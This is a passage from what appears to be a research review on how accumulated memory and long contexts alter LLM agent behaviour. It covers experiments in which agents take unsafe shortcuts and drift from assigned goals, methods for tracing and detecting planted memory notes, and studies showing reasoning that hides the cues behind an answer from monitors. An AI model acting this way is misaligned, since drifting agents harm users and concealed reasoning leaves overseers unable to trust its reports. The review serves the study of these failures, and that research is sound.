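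The researchers also wrote 40 histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a questionable shortcut had earned good ratings. Seven models then handled a new request with one of these histories in the context. On average, they took an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases, and never did so without the history. Telling them to treat memories as references instead of rules lowered the average to 51.4%.

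In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved safely until about round 60, when its rate of unsafe actions jumped. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that specific incidents can trigger this kind of change, which would make the refund a localized cause. But they tested only ten requests every ten rounds, and the logs cannot establish what would have happened without the refund. The roughly fifty earlier conversations might have brought the agent close to a threshold. Replaying the simulation without the refund, and again with the refund but without the earlier history, would help distinguish these explanations.

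Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide better evidence of gradual accumulation, because they gave an agent the same requests as its memory grew. On two invented office workloads, systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%. A system that kept only recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%. The requests were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates don't estimate how often violations occur in normal use.

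Shuffling the order of the interactions did not remove the upward trend, although it greatly reduced the effect in a system that arranges its notes in a tree. The amount of stored material therefore seems to matter more than its order. Systems that often retrieved summaries tended to have more violations than those that retrieved original text, but the eight systems differed in other ways.

Memories can also affect choices that they don't apply to. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The notes degraded the settings the models chose for their tools in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The control also contained notes, so the presence of a memory alone cannot explain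 the difference.

### Goal drift

An agent's record of its own actions can also pull it away from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The fund's goal was to reduce carbon emissions, but the agents first had to pursue profit for a set number of steps before returning to that goal. Longer profit phases led to more drift, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents more often failed to sell conflicting stocks they already held than bought new ones.

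To test whether length caused the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the total length the same. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier turns, much as models copy examples in a long prompt.

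The second test is only suggestive. An agent that copies random text cannot use its trading tools, and the score counts that failure as drift, so the test measures copying of form more than adoption of a goal. Most correlations with the original results were also not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the goal was profit and messages pressed them to cut emissions, these models barely drifted over 30 steps. When the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually moved even further from the goal. In the longest test with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

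A model that takes over inherits a portfolio as well as a text history. The drift score depends on current holdings, so it starts high regardless of how the new model responds to the history. Giving the model the same portfolio with a neutral account of how it arose would separate the effect of the holdings from the effect of the text. The effect of an inherited history also varied greatly between the trading test and a second test set in an emergency room.

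### Attributing an action to memory entries

A provenance log records which notes the agent retrieved and, if the system preserves links, where they came from. Keeping one takes little compute because it needs no extra model runs. The log can narrow the search for causes, but it can't establish which notes affected the agent's action. If fifty notes jointly caused an action, a complete log would list all fifty, but it would list irrelevant notes in the same way.

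Other methods score the steps of an agent's run. In an example from *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), an agent acting as a fitness coach advised a user with a knee injury to train gently. The method gave high scores to an earlier reply about the injury and to the step that retrieved the memory of it. Those scores make sense when a single fact decides the advice. If fifty notes each had a slight influence instead, the retrieval step could still score highly, because every note passes through it.

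Benchmarks can make the problem worse. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) labels one primary cause for each action, sometimes a stored memory, and treats other findings as supporting evidence. If an action had fifty equal causes, the benchmark would have no label to match a tool that correctly reported all of them.

Replaying the agent without a note tests that note's influence directly. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harmful action, removes one retrieved note at a time and runs the agent again. Each note's score is the reduction in harm when it is removed. This is a leave-one-out score, so it can miss redundant notes.

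*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a suspicious note to remove any harmful direction while keeping its useful content. It then continues the task with each version of the note and checks whether the rewrite changes the next action, prevents an attack, prevents a policy violation, or makes a failing task succeed. It repeats each comparison three times and records a difference if it appears in at least two.

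The majority-vote rule discards weak effects. If a note changes the next action in 10% of comparisons, the vote will record a change less than 3% of the time. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that testing notes one at a time misses interactions among them.

With four retrieved notes and three repetitions, each action needs 15 continuations, three with the original notes and three with each of the four notes rewritten in turn. If a task has 20 actions and every continuation runs to the end, the total is equivalent to about 158 runs of the whole task. Testing every combination of rewritten notes would take about 504. That is a lot of compute but feasible, and it would show whether the notes have overlapping effects or affect the action only in combination. The small number of retrieved notes makes this final step easier to study than a prompt with 144 examples.

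To avoid these runs in daily use, Pan and colleagues train a model to predict the results from the notes, the task and the actions so far. The model adds about 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay is roughly 20 times slower. But the predictions will miss joint effects if the training labels miss them.

None of these replays measures the effect of the original notes behind a summary. To measure it, researchers would have to remove groups of those notes, rebuild the summary, and test the agent with each new version. This would capture only the direct effect of the missing notes. To include indirect effects, such as the cheap trains that the assistant booked because of the notes, researchers would also have to rerun the agent's later tasks. With 1,000 past tasks, 200 such tests could require up to 200,000 task runs.

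### Detecting planted notes

Experiments with planted notes show how replay behaves as the number of causes grows, because the researchers know which notes are responsible. Tan and colleagues combine their replay score with a score for notes that contradict similar ones, then remove the highest-scoring notes and measure how often the attack still succeeds.

| Task, with GPT-4o | Share of notes planted | Attack success before | After |
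|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 20% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Answering questions | 25% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Shopping | 15% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 83.3% | 86.7% |

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to redundancy. Once planted notes are common, they also stop looking unusual, because they agree with one another. Each score was much less effective alone, even when planted notes were rarer. When 20% of notes were planted, removing notes by the replay score alone still let the attack succeed 32% of the time. The combined method was also sensitive to the weighting of the two scores. With a replay weight of 0.6 the attack never succeeded, but with weights of 0.4 and 0.8 it succeeded 34% and 29% of the time.

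Pan and colleagues' trained model finds individual harmful notes better than general-purpose models do, but it still raises many false alarms. On the hardest of their three detection benchmarks, about 4% of the notes changed the behaviour of an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless notes, the trained model found 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 5 when given examples. About four in five flagged notes would therefore be harmless.

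Action logs are even less informative. Leong tested a detector that looks for an agent reading its memory and then sending information. Harmless sessions often follow the same sequence, and the detector flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of them. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

The effect of a planted note can also come from copies the agent has made of it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes persistence, where the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, where it has copied the content into new entries or rewritten old ones to include it. After propagation, deleting the original would leave the copies in place.

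Before the agent replies, Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor checks for ordinary notes that are likely to cause a violation. It caught 97.0% of violations in a simulated medical practice and 98.4% in a university office. Judging by its other scores, only about half of its alarms were correct in the first setting and about 40% in the second. Because it evaluates the retrieved notes together with the request, it could in principle detect a harmful combination without identifying which note is responsible.

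### Three effects that a replay can confuse

Removing a note can change what the agent reads, which other notes it receives and how long its context is, depending on how the run is replayed.

| Replay | Content of the tested note | Other notes in the context | Length of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the note from the store and search again | Removed | May change | May change |
| Delete the note from the recorded context | Removed | Same | Shorter |
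| Replace the note with a neutral one of equal length | Changed | Same | Same |
| Keep the note and add unrelated text | Same | Same | Longer |

Repeating the memory search after deleting a note can hide that note's influence. Suppose the store holds the fifty travel notes in their original form and the agent retrieves the four closest matches. If an investigator deletes one of the four, the search returns the next closest match, which says much the same. Even after 46 deletions, the agent would still receive four notes. Tan and colleagues searched again after each deletion in their shopping test because they had no record of which notes the agent had retrieved. This method measures the practical effect of deleting a note from the store, but it can understate how much the note influenced the original action.

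Pan and colleagues use a model to rewrite a note, which is close to replacing it with a neutral note of equal length, although the model might change more than the harmful part. To study retrieval separately, researchers could compare the notes the search selected with an equal number chosen at random from the same store.

The effect of context length depends on what text is added. Arike and colleagues found little drift after a long run of one repeated token. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, however, a fixed risky note became more dangerous as harmless developer notes accumulated around it. Those notes discussed configurations and services, so they may have made handling credentials seem routine. Repeating the test with equally long notes about cooking would help separate this effect from that of length.

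Shao and colleagues' coding experiment compared an agent that had strategies in its context with one that had none. The fall in refusals could therefore have come from the strategies' advice, the amount of text about coding, or both. Testing a third agent with neutral coding notes of the same length would show how much of the fall came from what the first agent had learned.

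## Can a model report that a long context has moved it?

Models that write out their reasoning before answering often leave out something that affected the answer. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this with an influence that no single part of the context contained. They gave models multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, after a series of worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that they reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example had the same letter, such as A. This biased the models towards that letter, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed reasoning to support that answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning never mentioned the features that had biased the models.

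### A pattern that no example states

Suppose a prompt contains ten examples with four options each, and the answer to all ten is A. If the answers were random, a single A would be unremarkable, with a probability of one in four, but ten out of ten would happen only about once in a million times. Each example therefore adds 1.39 to the log-odds that the answer is always A rather than random. If the probability that the answer is always A starts at one in 10,000, it is only 29% after six examples, but reaches 62% after seven and 99% after ten. Removing any one of the ten lowers it to 96%.

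No sentence in the prompt states the pattern, so a model could not report it by quoting a passage. It would have to describe the list as a whole and recognise that the list had affected its answer. Changing one answer from A to B would reveal more than deleting an example, because a B contradicts the pattern, while a deletion removes only a little of the evidence for it.

### Hints and patterns in tests of reasoning models

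In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. They added cues to factual questions and kept the cases where a model switched to the answer the cue suggested. A judge model checked whether the written reasoning described the cue's effect on the answer. Reasoning that only repeated the cue did not pass. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which the reasoning passed.

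| Cue | Form | Qwen (QwQ-32B) | Gemini 2.0 | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | Single visible hint | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A long argument for one option | Single visible passage | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | Single visible hint | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A black square beside the correct option | Pattern across examples, plus one mark on the final question | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |

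All three reasoning models mentioned the black squares at most about half as often as the professor's opinion. They mentioned the inserted answer even less often, and almost never reported changing their answer because a user asked "Are you sure?". A cue's form therefore doesn't fully explain how often models mention it. Chua and Evans suggest that models may treat some cues as more acceptable to mention than others.

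The black squares are also easier to report than a pattern of A answers because the final question contains a square that the model can point to, even though the model learns what the square means from the examples. Chua and Evans did not include the "always A" pattern among their seven cues. Models also switched answers 1% to 5% of the time without any cue, so the cue may not have caused some of the switches where the model didn't mention it.

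*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used single visible hints, such as a prompt that gave the answer to a trigonometry problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. These rates depend heavily on the test, since DeepSeek-R1's was 59% with the professor's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a prompt conveys a preference.

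Other tests have used patterns. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 11B biased examples, among other conditions. Some of the reasoning correctly supported the right answer but then ended with the biased one. This switch was more abrupt when the reasoning did not mention the bias. A reader could tell that something had interfered with the reasoning but could not tell what it was.

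*Pattern over Pixels* (2026) found a similar conflict when models wrote code from screenshots in which one of several repeated elements differed from the rest. In many cases, Claude and Gemini models described the difference, and sometimes estimated the correct value, before following the pattern anyway. Their reasoning showed the pattern's influence fairly openly, since it appealed to the idea that repeated elements should match. But a slant shared by a hundred paragraphs may be harder to name than a row of matching elements.

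### When irrelevant text shortens the reasoning

A long context can also change how a model reasons without pushing it towards any particular answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems with and without 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each one. The table shows the results on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with the plays | Change | Accuracy, alone → with the plays |
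|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% → 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% → 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% → 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% → 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% → 80.3% |

The paper's largest reduction, 74%, came from a different condition, in which Gemini had already answered one unrelated question in the same conversation. The subject of the added text seems to matter little, because mathematical lemmas and proofs shortened the reasoning of two models about as much as Shakespeare did.

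Rodionov and colleagues read models' reasoning on a set of easier mathematics problems, and give the most detail on Qwen3-32B. They saw no sign that the model had misunderstood the task. It mentioned the plays only briefly, described them as irrelevant and moved on. During one geometry problem, for example, it wrote that Coriolanus becomes consul and is then exiled, and that this had nothing to do with the question.

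That remark is correct about the content of the plays but misses their effect. With the plays in the context, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter, so most of the lost text came from the stage where models usually check their work. To test why, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, cut the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of added text. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the added text must have caused the increase.

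The effect grows with the amount of added text, but not in proportion to it. For Qwen3.5-27B on the easier problems, a few hundred tokens shortened the reasoning by 18%, while much longer additions shortened it by about 50%. A large part of the influence may therefore come from the presence of any extra text, and the rest from its length. In either case, it would be wrong to cite a particular line of Shakespeare as the cause. A monitor that read only the written reasoning would find a tidy solution and a correct comment about irrelevant text.

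### Three reasons for silence

When written reasoning leaves out an influence, the explanation could be any of the following.

| Reason for the omission | In the "always A" case | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent the influence | No activation records that the examples affected the answer | Repeated failure to find it with methods known to detect similar influences |
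| The model represents the influence but does not mention it | The activations record the pattern and its effect, but the reasoning covers only the question | Finding that record, and showing that altering it changes the answer |
| The model gives a true but incomplete reason | The reasoning cites a fact that really did favour A | Removing the fact weakens the preference for A but does not eliminate it |

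The Shakespeare results could be a case of the first kind, since a model can represent that its context contains a play without representing that the play has made it check less. Asking the model how sure it is would not expose the problem either, because the context that reduced checking also made the model report more confidence. When Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rate its confidence in the same unfinished reasoning, it chose the highest rating 62.0% of the time with no added text and 90.4% of the time with 16,000 added tokens.

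Training could produce the second kind of silence. Chua and Evans took pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one describing the cue's influence and one not, and asked GPT-4o to score them as a reward model would. Excluding draws, GPT-4o preferred the response that didn't describe the influence in 63% to 71% of cases, depending on which model had written the pair. Training on such scores would teach a model not to mention cues that influenced it. This evidence is indirect because the researchers used GPT-4o in place of reward models they could not access.

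An incomplete reason is harder to notice, because the part the model gives can be true. If a model reads a hundred articles against a policy and cites two of them, those two may well have influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also reports that its measure of faithfulness rose above 0.8 for two models as the number of sampled explanations went from 1 to 32. That figure is less reassuring if one mention among the samples is enough, because a model that mentioned a hint only 5% of the time would have an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 32 independent attempts.

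If a model doesn't mention the context when explaining its answer, that does not show that the context caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that, even with no planted hint, models sometimes answered "yes" both to whether X is bigger than Y and to whether Y is bigger than X, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rates were as high as 13%.

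### Asking what would have changed the answer

A more precise question to ask the model is whether its answer would change if part of the context were missing. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured how edits to prompts affected the answers of two Qwen models, then trained the models to answer questions of this kind about those edits. The models also became much better at predicting whether removing a single visible hint would change their answer, although the training had not targeted hints.

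The improved reports seem to be good guesses from the text, which an outside reader could also make, rather than the result of introspection. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. In a separate test, a model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model itself did after the same training.

When an influence is spread across a context, the right answer depends on how much of the text the question covers. If the ten "always A" examples had changed a model's answer, the model should say "no" when asked whether removing one of them would restore the original answer, and "yes" when asked about removing all ten. Karvonen and colleagues' evaluation counts an edit as effective only if it changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and it filters out edits that change several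 things at once. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise the combined effect of many passages. Asking a model about its opinions has a further weakness, since Geng and colleagues found that stated beliefs and behaviour can change separately.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account and translate its activations into words. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed it as a general tool in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The training uses questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

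A natural language autoencoder needs no such questions for its main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the other, AR, tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training reduces the average of

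‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

so the text has to carry information about the activation. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The method has revealed influences that models did not mention. In one test, the instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the translation of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the model represented the influence but left it out of its answer, though the influence came from a single line rather than a long context.

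In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages. Translations taken throughout five transcripts referred to the language the model would answer in well before it used that language. Reading translations at many positions could show an influence building up over a context. In this case, however, the researchers traced the habit to faulty training data, so the context supplied only slight cues.

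The translations often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Claims about broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur at several positions. This helps when looking for a diffuse influence, which is more likely to appear as a theme than as a detail. But each activation's translation is about 500 tokens long, so translating every position in a 100,000-token context would produce 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every position in contexts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

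A model may still represent an influence that a translation of its activations doesn't mention. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent access to oracles, autoencoders or a third tool that lists active features. None of these tools helped the agent predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The autoencoder's texts usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they explicitly linked the two in only 0.6% of cases.

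### The closest test to an accumulated influence

No one appears to have tested an activation-to-text method on an influence that builds up over a long context. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come closest in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. In 438 cases the square caused the wrong answer, and in another 438 the model gave the same wrong answer without it. A judge had to tell the two kinds of case apart from a translation of the activation at the last square.

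Performance improved only during the first 100 training steps. Adding activations from other layers and earlier positions helped little. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a better translator could report that squares mark correct answers, but not whether this square had changed the model's answer. The test is also limited, like Chua and Evans's version, by the visible mark in the final question. The researchers did not vary the number of examples, so the results don't show whether a translation changes as evidence accumulates.

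They also tried averaging activations over neighbouring tokens before translating them, so that a long transcript needs fewer translations. As with probes, averaging weakens a signal present at one token but not one present at every token. When Qwen had invented a fact, wider windows made the translations more likely to reveal this, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also averages activations to find features that persist through a whole conversation turn, but it produces a list of features instead of a written description.

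Averaging should help with a slant that runs through every paragraph. It would help less with the "always A" pattern, which is a relation between answers that are far apart. Each window would contain only a few ordinary answers, unless the model had already combined the answers at some position.
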